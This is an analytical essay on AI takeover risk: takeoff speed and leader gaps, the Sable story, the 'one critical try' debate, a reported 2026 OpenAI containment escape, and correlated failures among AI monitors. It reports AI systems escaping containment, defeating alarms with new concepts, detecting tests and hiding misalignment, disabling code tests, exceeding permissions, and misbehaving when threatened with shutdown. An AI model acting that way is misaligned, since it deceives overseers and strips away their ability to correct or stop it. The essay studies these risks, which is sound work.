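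They made the same substitution in the AI Futures Project's model, using Kokotajlo's assumptions. This raised the probability, from 51% to 88%, that improving taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations because they assume that a trend measured on one chip over less than a year will continue in data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips. The evidence from 2026 makes a self-sustaining loop considerably more plausible than it was a year earlier, but it doesn't establish that *r* is above 1.

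### How a short lag becomes a large gap

If two developers follow the same path three months apart, and capability doubles every six months, the leader is always 2^(3/6), or about 1.41, times as capable as the follower.

Now suppose that progress accelerates, so that the leader's capability at time *t* is

*C* ÷ (*T* − *t*)

where *C* is a constant and *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Capability doubles each time the remaining time halves. The follower reaches every level three months later, so the leader's advantage is

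(*T* − *t* + 3) ÷ (*T* − *t*)

with time in months. The table counts a month as four weeks.

| Time before *T* | Advantage with steady doubling | Advantage with accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| 3 months | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1 month | 1.41 | 4 |
| 1 week | 1.41 | 13 |
| 1 day | 1.41 | 85 |

A year before *T*, the accelerating race looks closer than the steady one. After that, the follower's lag in calendar time doesn't grow, but it still falls far behind in capability. If capability adds up across companies, a leader with two equal rivals overtakes both combined three months before *T*. With eleven equal rivals, this happens in about the last eight days.

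Under the formula, each doubling of capability takes half as long as the last, whereas with an *r* of 1.2 it would take about 89% as long. But progress accelerates for any *r* above 1, so a fixed lag eventually becomes an enormous gap in capability if nothing interrupts the process. The leader's advantage stays constant when *r* is exactly 1 and shrinks towards nothing when *r* is below 1, because progress slows and a three-month lead matters less and less.

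### Limits on the gap

No real system can improve without limit. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues consider a multiplier of 100 and a training cost that had been halving every year. The cost would then halve about every three and a half days, but perhaps only five to ten times before researchers ran out of improvements, for a total gain of between 32-fold and about 1,000-fold. A follower three months behind would reach the same plateau three months later, closing most of the gap. The leader would therefore have an overwhelming advantage for about as long as the follower's lag. It would have to secure a lasting advantage in that time, for example by seizing power or cutting off its rival's chips.

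Leaks can shorten the lag. An employee can explain many algorithmic secrets in conversation, and in the scenario a spy keeps passing them to Beijing until August 2027. Stealing the model is harder but gives the thief much more. After China takes Agent-2, OpenBrain closes most of its fast outside connections, so that copying the next model would take more than three months, by which time the copy would be badly out of date. Real companies may be less secure. In August 2026 the authors doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by mid-2026 in the story.

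A stolen model is also less useful to a company with fewer chips. Even with Agent-2, DeepCent advances at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. American companies, by contrast, share suppliers, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 80% of their AI chips in the scenario. A leader that relies on TSMC can't easily get better hardware than its American rivals, which helps to keep them close. But a government that controls the supply can also create a gap, as the president does in the second ending by moving the other companies' computing power to OpenBrain.

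### Why parity may not last

The near-parity of 2026 developed while people still did much of the research and its pace was fairly steady. A lag of a few months could matter far more once AI does nearly all of the research. If *r* then stays above 1 for long enough, a fast takeoff can cause a local one, even if the leader never makes a discovery that its rivals miss.

The companies may not see this coming from the rankings. In the accelerating example, the leader is only 25% ahead a year before *T*, less than it would be with steady doubling. A better warning would be doubling times that keep falling, especially inside a company that keeps its best models for its own research. If the doublings slow down, or if ideas and stolen models spread within days, the followers could stay close until superintelligence.

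## The Sable scenario and the dispute over one chance

In AI 2027, AI automates AI research and later takes control of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote a takeover story for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) in which AI doesn't automate AI research first. The book argues that if any company builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. Readers disagree about whether the story still depends on a fast takeoff, and about whether humanity would have only one chance if takeoff were slow.

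### The story

An AI company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable, which combines three technical advances. One of them, parallel scaling, lets it get better results by thinking on many chips at once. Another has it reason mostly in lists of 16,384 numbers instead of in English. AI gets more done that way, so a company that refused to use it would fall behind its competitors. Galvanic has other AIs translate some of this reasoning into words, but the translation is imperfect.

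Galvanic's engineers leave Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. It works out that new skills would help it, that it can acquire them by changing its own internal numbers, and that it could escape from the data centre. Galvanic has trained it not to pursue such plans and has alarms that should go off if it does. But by then Sable has developed its own concepts, which the alarms don't recognise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to an alarm that reacts to thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts, in English or in Spanish, but fails once the thoughts are about electricity and air pressure instead.

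Sable escapes and takes control of the world within months, and the drugs and viruses it develops play a large part in this. It becomes vastly more intelligent and starts to build molecular machines only after taking control.

### Self-improvement in the story

Clara Collier wrote in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, that fast takeoff plays a major role in the Sable scenario and that the authors barely defend it. Yudkowsky had replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Collier disagreed because she found it hard to believe in certain doom without some radical discontinuity.

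Max Harms, who works at MIRI but did not write the book, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the story contains nothing like an intelligence explosion until Sable already controls the planet. He said Yudkowsky and Soares chose an AI that can't improve itself much in order to show that their argument works without foom, although Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely.

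Yudkowsky and Soares's own statements support Harms on this point and don't rely on a local takeoff. They write that they could have told a story with thousands of superhuman AIs around the world, all waiting for the day when a change of strategy would succeed militarily. In the book's online supplement, they call it a hard question whether a single AI would come to dominate.

Collier then conceded in a comment that she had chosen the most extreme formulation and that it was inaccurate. She still thought the story needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between Sable and the models before it. As she read it, Sable acquires both the ability and the desire to escape in a single night, and safeguards that had worked on every earlier model fail at the same time.

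Other readers disputed the details. One pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares say Sable's thoughts are not really unprecedented, since researchers had seen models think about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024. Sable is the first model capable enough to carry out such a plan, and every takeover story must include a first model like that, however smooth the progress. He thought that OpenAI's first reasoning model, like Sable, had combined several large advances in one generation, but he still considered the story more abrupt than the most likely future.

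Another reader thought Collier's objection still held despite her mistakes. During the night, Sable develops a new way of thinking that both makes it more capable and defeats the monitoring, and in a more gradual story these two changes might not happen together. But the monitoring could fail without any jump in capability. A company might loosen its safeguards as an experiment, see only good behaviour because the model detects that it is being observed, and leave the safeguards loose.

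The story therefore has a discontinuity but no intelligence explosion. The discontinuity matters to the plot because it leaves Galvanic no time to discover that its alarms have stopped working. If Galvanic did discover this, Yudkowsky and Soares write, it might abort the run and look for a deeper solution, but meanwhile a less careful company "would charge ahead". At that point their argument depends on competition between companies rather than on speed.

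### Whether gradual progress gives more chances

The larger disagreement was about the claim in Collier's review that if AI progress is continuous, even if relatively fast, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal". She thought the claim that humanity has only one chance rested on a hidden assumption that present systems are so unlike a superintelligence that studying them can't teach us anything.

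Harms answered with an analogy. Suppose astronomers detect an asteroid heading for Earth so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers already have spacecraft and know a great deal about flying them. That earlier work is relevant and helps, but they still have only one attempt, because a failure would be global, lethal and irreversible.

He agreed that a long, slow period with weaker AI would be valuable because people could learn from failures at related and probably easier tasks. But if a weaker AI tries to take over the world and fails, its developers still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

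Collier replied that this assumed the AI would be able to take over the world, and she saw no reason to think that every misaligned superintelligence would have that ability. Whether an AI could take over would also depend on the world it is in. She expected a wide range of capability levels at which AIs surpass human experts but can't overthrow humanity alone, and in that range the outcome depends on what people and other AIs do. In bioengineering, for example, the biologists she had asked were very skeptical that an AI could do what such scenarios require without many slow real-world experiments.

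She also clarified that she thought gradual progress might keep people safe, not that it definitely would. She argued that a book claiming that everyone will certainly die has to rule out this possibility. She would have accepted the claim that there is an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying.

Harms was right that her original sentence doesn't follow. Her revised objection is stronger, because even if people get only one chance, that alone doesn't mean they will waste it.

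### How many critical tries there are

One commenter on Harms's reply argued that there would be a single chance only if takeoff were both fast and local. In that case, developers couldn't go back and fix their mistakes. Otherwise, companies would release imperfect systems, observe the failures and correct them in the next version. For example, developers learned to fix the open hostility that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, showed in 2023. On this view, many AIs would gradually take over more of the world's work and wealth, and no single release would have to be perfect.

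The commenter compared this to genetic engineering. If parents could give their children ever better genes, enhanced people would eventually surpass everyone else in every way. They would rise through companies and governments over several generations, and nobody could name the day scientists created "the superhuman".

But this example still has a first day when the enhanced people could seize power by force if they acted together. The commenter acknowledged this but expected them not to. That is a prediction about what they would choose, so everyone else would still face a critical try. Carlsmith warns that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening, and a gradual transition makes it harder to recognise.

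Another commenter pointed out that anyone who rejects the single chance altogether must believe that people will be able to contain every failure, at every level of capability. That position is coherent, but it goes well beyond the claim that progress will be gradual. A third commenter worried that people might lose the ability to change course long before any visible takeover, because companies and investors will have become too dependent on AI to stop.

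The phrase "only one chance" is also misleading because it makes success sound final. If the first AI that could take over the world behaves well, somebody will probably build a stronger one, and that will be another critical try. Carlsmith points out that a failure that must never happen has to be avoided on later tries as well as the first. There could be hundreds of critical tries. If each carried an independent 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred tries would be about 63%.

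### Learning before the first critical try

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often moved between the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and the claim that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepted the first claim and rejected the second.

Carlsmith also thinks that failures short of catastrophe can teach people a great deal. For instance, developers might catch an AI attempting a takeover and study how it happened. He adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing. They usually do this by practising in safer situations that are similar enough to the dangerous one. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface, so only the last part of the journey was still untried.

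MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the danger of extinction from AI, is much more pessimistic. It argues that many of the problems of aligning a superintelligence do not naturally appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, which leaves "little time to iterate". It also argues that AI is unlikely to stay near human level for long. In the board game Go, AI took about a year to go from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

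Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected in the comments that broad skills such as software engineering might develop more slowly. If AIs about as good as people exist for several years before far more capable ones, the danger will be more obvious by the time superintelligence arrives. Researchers will also have studied how misalignment develops, with help from AIs. They could give some jobs to these weaker AIs, under safeguards, instead of trusting a superintelligence to do them. Shlegeris put the overall chance of an AI takeover at about 35%, and thought that a three-year gap between human-level AIs and far more capable ones would make a takeover about a third as likely.

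One of the editors of *The Problem* replied that discussing the distinction between fast and slow takeoff would waste space in a short introduction, since MIRI expected disaster either way. Shlegeris answered with an analogy. Someone might fear that an enemy will invade the United States, not know on which coast, and want a larger army in either case. It would still be wrong to tell people that the invasion will come in the east, because listeners would then misjudge the argument.

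Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague, estimated how much alignment work might get done in even a short window. He imagined a company whose AIs are as good as the best human researchers, think 50 times as fast as people and do three million years of work each year. If the company puts a fifth of this effort into alignment, two months of that work would equal about eight years of work by 10,000 top researchers. The figures are very uncertain, and the experiments would still compete for chips.

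The calculation also requires AIs that already try hard to do alignment research well. The MIRI editor objected that this assumes much of what Greenblatt needed to show. Greenblatt estimated a roughly 40% chance that such AIs would be scheming, or secretly working against their developers while appearing to cooperate. He therefore saw the main problem as aligning AIs of about human ability and then handing the rest of the work to them. The editor doubted that methods that work on current models would still work on AIs able to do open-ended research.

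Yudkowsky joined the discussion to deny that gradual progress solves the problem. He asked readers to imagine a city that raises a dragon. While the dragon is small, the city can make mistakes and learn from them. Later the dragon is strong enough to burn the city down, and the methods that worked on the small dragon have to work on the large one on the first try. He argued that this is true whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, and even if the city has a hundred dragons with different owners.

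Shlegeris agreed that nobody can remove all the risk. But he thought the argument showed only that people must move from one situation to another, and most such moves go well. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He thought that to show safety methods will probably fail, Yudkowsky would have to say what changes when an AI becomes able to take over, and why that change would make those methods fail.

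### What a clean record proves

This dispute has a simple statistical form. Suppose developers give an AI 1,000 opportunities to misbehave, in situations where nothing irreversible can happen, and it never does. If the AI fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^1000. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that brings this chance down to 5%:

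(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If the true failure rate were above 0.3%, the developers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. After *n* trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million such trials.

A failure rate of 0.3% may not be low enough, because an AI that fails that often has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in a hundred critical situations. The trials may also be less independent than they look. Suppose they consist of ten basic situations, each with a hundred small variations, and the AI behaves the same way in every variation of a situation. The developers then have ten independent trials rather than 1,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% instead of 0.3%.

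The bound also applies only to situations like the ones in the trials. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the critical situation differs in some way that matters, and that the AI would then fail half the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the difficulty:

chance of failure ≤ (0.9 × 0.003) + (0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.053

The total is about 5%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the situation is different. A million clean trials would reduce the first term almost to zero and leave the total at about 5%. To lower it, developers have to make their tests more realistic or find out more about how the AI makes its choices.

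Deception is the worst case, because the AI may know whether it is in a test. A misaligned AI that recognises every test can behave perfectly in all 1,000 trials, exactly as an aligned one would, so the record can't be used to tell them apart. But if it mistakes one test in a hundred for a real opportunity and acts on it, the chance of a clean record falls to about 1 in 23,000. If it makes this mistake once in 10,000 tests, the chance is about 90%. So a clean record is evidence of alignment only if the tests would fool a misaligned AI at least occasionally.

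### Whether the critical situation resembles the tests

One commenter on *The Problem* compared such an AI to a satellite with a test mode and a launch mode that run very different software. If its engineers can test it only in test mode, they will be nervous at the launch however well the tests went. The commenter doubted that anyone could build a fake opportunity convincing enough to fool a superintelligence. Shlegeris thought that researchers could at least fool weaker AIs this way and so improve their alignment methods. Those methods would still have to work on the stronger AI.

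Harms gave another reason why the first dangerous AI might behave differently. A model that clearly can't take over the world gains nothing from thinking about how, so the first model that could take over might also be the first to put serious effort into scheming. He considered this uncertain, and said his argument about having one chance didn't depend on it.

Safety training has already failed to carry over in less dramatic ways. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse forbidden requests, and that in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. OpenAI wants every large training run to have a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) concedes that it is hard to make such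 arguments as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

Yudkowsky expected many things to change at once. He imagined two dozen differences between the situations in which people survive a failure and those in which they don't. Twelve of them give early signs that people notice, careful researchers find six more by looking for them, and the last six surprise everyone. A third of the solutions that worked in testing then fail, which he thought would be enough to kill everybody.

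Another commenter objected that the odds depend on how the solutions fit together. If people need six solutions, and each has an independent two-thirds chance of holding up, all six hold up only about 9% of the time. But if the solutions are six monitors, and an alarm from any one of them is enough to stop the AI, the chance that all six fail is about 1 in 700. This is a strong argument for many different safeguards, but it is weaker if one change can defeat them all, as Sable's new concepts do with Galvanic's alarms.

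Shlegeris doubted that so many things would change at once if progress were gradual, because machine learning rarely produces many sudden jumps together. He also distinguished the level of capability at which AIs start wanting to take over from the level at which they could succeed. If the desire comes much earlier, developers can catch AIs that are too weak to win and test remedies on them. If the ability comes much earlier, developers have AIs that surpass people at everything but don't want to take over, and these can help with alignment. The most dangerous case is when AIs reach both thresholds at about the same time, which a fast takeoff makes more likely.

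Some evidence suggests that the lessons from weaker models do carry over. Shlegeris said he knew of few strange behaviours in advanced models that researchers couldn't have found in much weaker ones if they had looked. He would start to expect more surprises if something entirely new appeared with every tenfold increase in computing power. Yudkowsky answered that people who could have noticed a problem in time but didn't would still die. Collier pointed to methods that had worked. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in September 2025, and open hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare in its conversations.

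Harms replied that open hostility is only one kind of failure, and that models also deceive users in quieter ways, such as by disabling the tests that check their code. Neither could point to a model that had a real opportunity to take over the world. All their evidence came from systems that people could still correct, and it is most useful for predicting how slightly stronger systems of the same kind will behave.

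### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A year after the book came out, a real research model at OpenAI got out of a restricted environment and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. OpenAI now trains frontier models without any live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test whether containment holds. Staff can order a halt to a research job, and a central system then stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

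According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), OpenAI had already disclosed other incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. On 28 September the company also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because the company had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

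OpenAI caught the failure, stopped work and changed its methods, which is how gradualists expect people to stay safe. The company learned from a failure short of catastrophe, as Carlsmith argues people can. It also stopped during a close race, which critics often doubt any company would do.

But not all the safeguards worked. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement from August, describes an earlier two-week pause in some training, during which the company hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. The model escaped soon after these improvements, though they may well have prevented other incidents.

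The incident was not a critical try, because the model had limited access, OpenAI could still shut down the work, and there is no sign that the model could have taken over the world. We therefore can't infer from it whether the same process would work on a model that could. A system that halts a model in 35 seconds is very useful when the model has strayed out of bounds, but it may be much less useful when the model expects the halt and has prepared for it, as Sable would.

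The pause is also limited evidence about competition. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that if one company stopped to find a deeper solution, a less careful one would carry on. OpenAI stopped for eleven days and so lost little ground, even in a race where the leaders were only weeks or months apart. A fault that took a year to understand would test a company's willingness to wait much more severely.

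## A world of many comparable AI systems

Suppose no project ever pulls far ahead. Thirty years from now, a dozen companies sell AI systems of about the same ability, and these systems run most of the world's banks, ports, power grids and armies. There was no local takeoff and perhaps no fast one, and any single AI that tried to seize power would have to overcome all the others. People would still be in danger if the AIs acted together, or if many of them went wrong at about the same time.

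### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith's essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes four kinds of DSA that AIs might have over humanity. An AI has a unilateral DSA if it could take over without help from any other AI. A group of AIs has a coordination DSA if its members are able to work together and could take over by doing so. A group has a short-term correlation DSA if its members would disempower humanity by all seeking power separately within a short period, and a long-term correlation DSA if this would happen even with long gaps between their attempts.

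| Kind of DSA | Example | What must go wrong | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI controls so many drones and networks that nobody could stop it | That AI tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Coordination | The AIs that command several rival armies could agree to turn on their governments | The AIs all choose to take over, and they coordinate | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and deny them secret ways to communicate |
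| Short-term correlation | During a war, AIs at hundreds of banks, ports and power companies could each seize what they run | They all do so within days or weeks | Keep ways to run vital services without these AIs, since blocking communication is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | AIs could escape from data centres in different countries, months apart | The escapes continue, and people fail to contain them | Find and contain each escaped AI before the next one escapes |

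Carlsmith treats copies of a model as one agent if they share a history and work towards the same outcomes in the world, so a million such copies could hold a unilateral DSA. If each copy cares only about what happens to itself, the copies are separate agents and would have to coordinate. AIs from different companies count as separate agents even if their goals are similar.

Many AIs could seek power in the same week without planning it together. A war or a natural disaster could make an attempt more likely to succeed for all of them at once. The first AI to rebel could also prompt the others to follow, because they might hope for a share of what it gains or expect people to tighten control over every AI once they have caught the first. One commenter on *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* added that almost any outside event could serve as the signal.

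Spreading power among many AIs still has a benefit. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith compares an AI that might seek power to an employee who could steal $10 million but has an even chance of failing or getting caught. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, and on how much she likes her job, dislikes lying and fears prison. An AI that can take over easily has little reason to fear failure and can choose a method it doesn't mind, so even a weak desire for power might be enough. An AI that needs help from others has much more to lose. People might therefore be safe with AIs whose motives are imperfect, as long as rebelling isn't worth the risk to those AIs.

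Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to prevent any single AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. He is less hopeful about avoiding what he calls global vulnerability, in which humanity stays in power only because AIs choose not to take over or because people actively stop them.

### Whether AIs that restrain one another could take over together

The obvious way to stop a powerful AI is to use other powerful AIs. Carlsmith's 2024 essay considers an argument that this safeguard creates a new danger:

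1. At some point, people will build an AI, called A, that could take over the world unless other powerful AIs restrained it.
2. People will therefore rely on other AIs, called B, C and D, to restrain A.
3. If B, C and D stopped restraining A, or helped it, people could not stop a takeover.
4. So A, B, C and D together have a coordination DSA.

The first step is plausible because people may need a superintelligent AI to defend a network against a superintelligent hacker, or to understand what another AI is doing. They may also need an army run by AI to fight another one. But people might restrain A with ordinary software that they can check, or with AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own. They would need less help from other AIs if defence turned out to be much easier than attack. Carlsmith finds the first step worryingly hard to avoid, though not certain.

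The fourth step doesn't follow from the others. A coordination DSA requires AIs that can coordinate, and the argument shows only that they would win if they did. Suppose B can communicate only through a channel that people monitor and understand. B could let A escape, but it has no safe way to propose a joint takeover or to find out whether C and D would join. Most armies could overthrow their governments if all the soldiers agreed to, but they rarely do, partly because a soldier who suggests it may get arrested.

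Keeping AIs from coordinating could therefore be an important safeguard, and Carlsmith considers research on it neglected. He expects it to work better on AIs that are only somewhat more capable than people. Highly superintelligent AIs, working in settings that people don't understand, would probably find ways to communicate. If development continues unchecked, he thinks some group of AIs will probably gain a coordination DSA eventually, and there would then be a first critical try for that group.

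Blocking communication between the systems also doesn't solve the correlation problem, because A doesn't need an agreement with B, C and D if they all happen to fail when A makes its attempt.

### How independent the systems are

Suppose that five AIs guard another AI, which can escape only if all five fail, and that each guard has a 10% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance of escape is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that half of each guard's risk comes from a single flaw that all five share. The chance that they all fail is then about 5%, which is 5,000 times as high, and adding more guards with the same flaw would barely reduce it.

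*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in bank lending. If several banks' models make nearly the same mistakes, applying to all of them for a loan is closer to having one try than several.

Companies can end up with similar models because they train on much of the same data, use similar methods and reward similar behaviour. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that severe misalignment in one company's model is therefore evidence about other companies' models. For example, any developer can accidentally reward the wrong behaviour in training. Many organisations also use the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can cause harm in several sectors at once.

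*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different designs.

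Some of this agreement arises because almost any model is likely to give certain wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models. They measured how differently the models wrote, using a compression program to detect shared patterns in their text, and compared the models' wrong answers on ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs that wrote most alike averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Choosing models that write differently might make a group of guards more independent, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance predicts.

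A simple formula shows how much correlation reduces the value of extra models. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different companies' models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 forecasters. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, so three people are worth 1.9 to 2.5. The models are now old, and some correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely event surprises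 every sensible forecaster.

Newer models may be even more alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 stock-trading scenarios and studied the behaviour that was not explained by the gap between a stock's price and its true value. More capable models were more similar in this behaviour. Coming from the same company made no significant difference, though there were only 21 pairs of models to compare. Averaging any number of these models would remove only about half of the unexplained variation, because the models share the rest.

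Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which AI traders could see a stock's true value. The more AI traders there were, the more accurate the price became. They then gave every trader the same false commentary, saying that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline, even though the traders had not planned anything together. The experiment shows how one message can push many AIs in the same wrong direction, as a short-term correlation failure requires. However, each run used copies of a single model, so the experiment did not test how a mixture of companies' models would react.

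Similar models can also be bad at checking one another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes similar results for software, from an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

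These studies are good evidence that several AI guards might miss the same attack. They are much weaker evidence that the guards would join it, because answering an exam question wrongly is very different from trying to seize power. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviour closer to joining an attack. It put ten models from five companies in simulated office jobs, where each model could discover a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and an opportunity to respond by misbehaving. The models' rates of misbehaviour differed by as much as 62 percentage points. Two Gemini models misbehaved most often, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did.

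The way a company trains its models therefore seems to strongly affect how they behave. If that remains true of much more capable AIs, a conspiracy that needs every company's model to join would probably fail. But good behaviour in a simulated office may not carry over to a real opportunity to take over the world, especially if the model can tell the office is a test.

### Critical tries without a decisive strategic advantage

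Carlsmith defines the first critical try by the moment when AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage. In a comment on *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Linch objected that the two ideas are separable. Suppose people make misaligned AIs essential to the world economy and realise only years later that they can't undo it. In that case, the critical try was the decision to depend on these AIs, even if people had protected themselves against any violent takeover. Linch pointed out that clever people often take money from others without force, through casinos, payday loans and needless warranties. More capable AIs might gain control of much of the world's wealth in a similar way.

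Another commenter proposed a definition that leaves out DSA. On this view, a critical try starts a new process that has a significant chance of going badly, that would make catastrophe much more likely if it did, and that people are unlikely to stop, either because they can't or because they aren't willing to.

Linch is right that the ideas are separable. An AI that can design a deadly pathogen but cannot defeat any army is another example. A decisive strategic advantage is only one way for a mistake to become irreversible.

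The commenter titotal wanted to keep the term "decisive strategic advantage" and abandon "first critical try", because nobody can identify such a try in advance. If an AI rebels and loses, people learn that the try wasn't critical, but if it behaves well they may never know. It is also unclear whether a try becomes critical when the AI's chance of winning is 50% or 99%. An overcautious AI might not realise that it could win. People would then pass their first critical try with a malevolent AI still running, and it might attack several versions later.

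Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that there may be no exact point at which an AI gains a DSA, only a series of AIs, each more likely to succeed than the last. With many comparable AIs, that point is even harder to identify, because each one's chances depend on what the others would do. The term still describes a real danger but doesn't help much in identifying when it begins.

### Gradual disempowerment

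*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the world without any AI trying to take it. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today largely because they need people. About 60% of US economic output goes to workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

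AI could remove this dependence. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that waits for human managers, and a country that automates its army may gain an advantage over one that does not, so both have good reason to hand over more work. As wages shrink, consumers have less influence over what companies produce. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some countries funded by oil revenue. Culture could also change, because AIs could keep spreading ideas that would otherwise tend to die out with the people who hold them and are badly harmed by them.

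Kulveit and colleagues expect that attempts to fix one of these problems will make another worse. If the government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but the government they rely on no longer needs them. The companies can also use their profits to lobby against limits on AI. People might end up living comfortably with little say over the future, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food. All this could happen even if every AI were aligned with its owner.

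Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the feedback that strengthens the trend. People who expect to lose their jobs and influence may oppose it by organising, striking or electing governments that restrict AI. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause great social conflict before the technology arrives, and that events could change direction or reverse. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed, particularly if each country fears falling behind rivals that automate faster.

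The term "first critical try" fits this case poorly because it concerns misaligned AI, and here every AI may be aligned with its owner. If the loss of control becomes irreversible, there must be a last moment when people could still have recovered, but nothing special has to happen then.

Suppose, for instance, that people start with all the influence over the world, lose 5% of their remaining share each year, and can reverse the decline only while they hold at least half. They pass the point of no return in the fourteenth year, but their decisions that year are no worse than any other year's. If they got everything right that year and lost no influence, but then carried on as before, they would pass the same point a year later.

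The broader definition, a new process that people are unlikely to stop, fits better. But the process would consist of millions of separate decisions to rely on AI, and no test of a single model before its release could show whether they add up to a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues instead propose measuring how much of the economy goes to AI and how many major corporate decisions AIs make, so that people can limit AI's influence while they still can. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Unlike in a sudden takeover, people would have many chances to notice the decline and correct it, but they would have less power to do so the longer they waited.

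## The agent foundations agenda of 2014

MIRI's early research concerned what theory people would need before they could trust an AI able to gain control of the world. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, described six research topics and explained why they chose them. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced the report in December 2014 under its original title, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI renamed it in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning.

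### What the agenda assumes

Soares and Fallenstein assumed that testing alone can't show that a very capable AI is safe. Their example was an experiment from 2002, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the program's designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this if the simulation left out radio waves. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted both good test results and an explanation of why a system should behave well.

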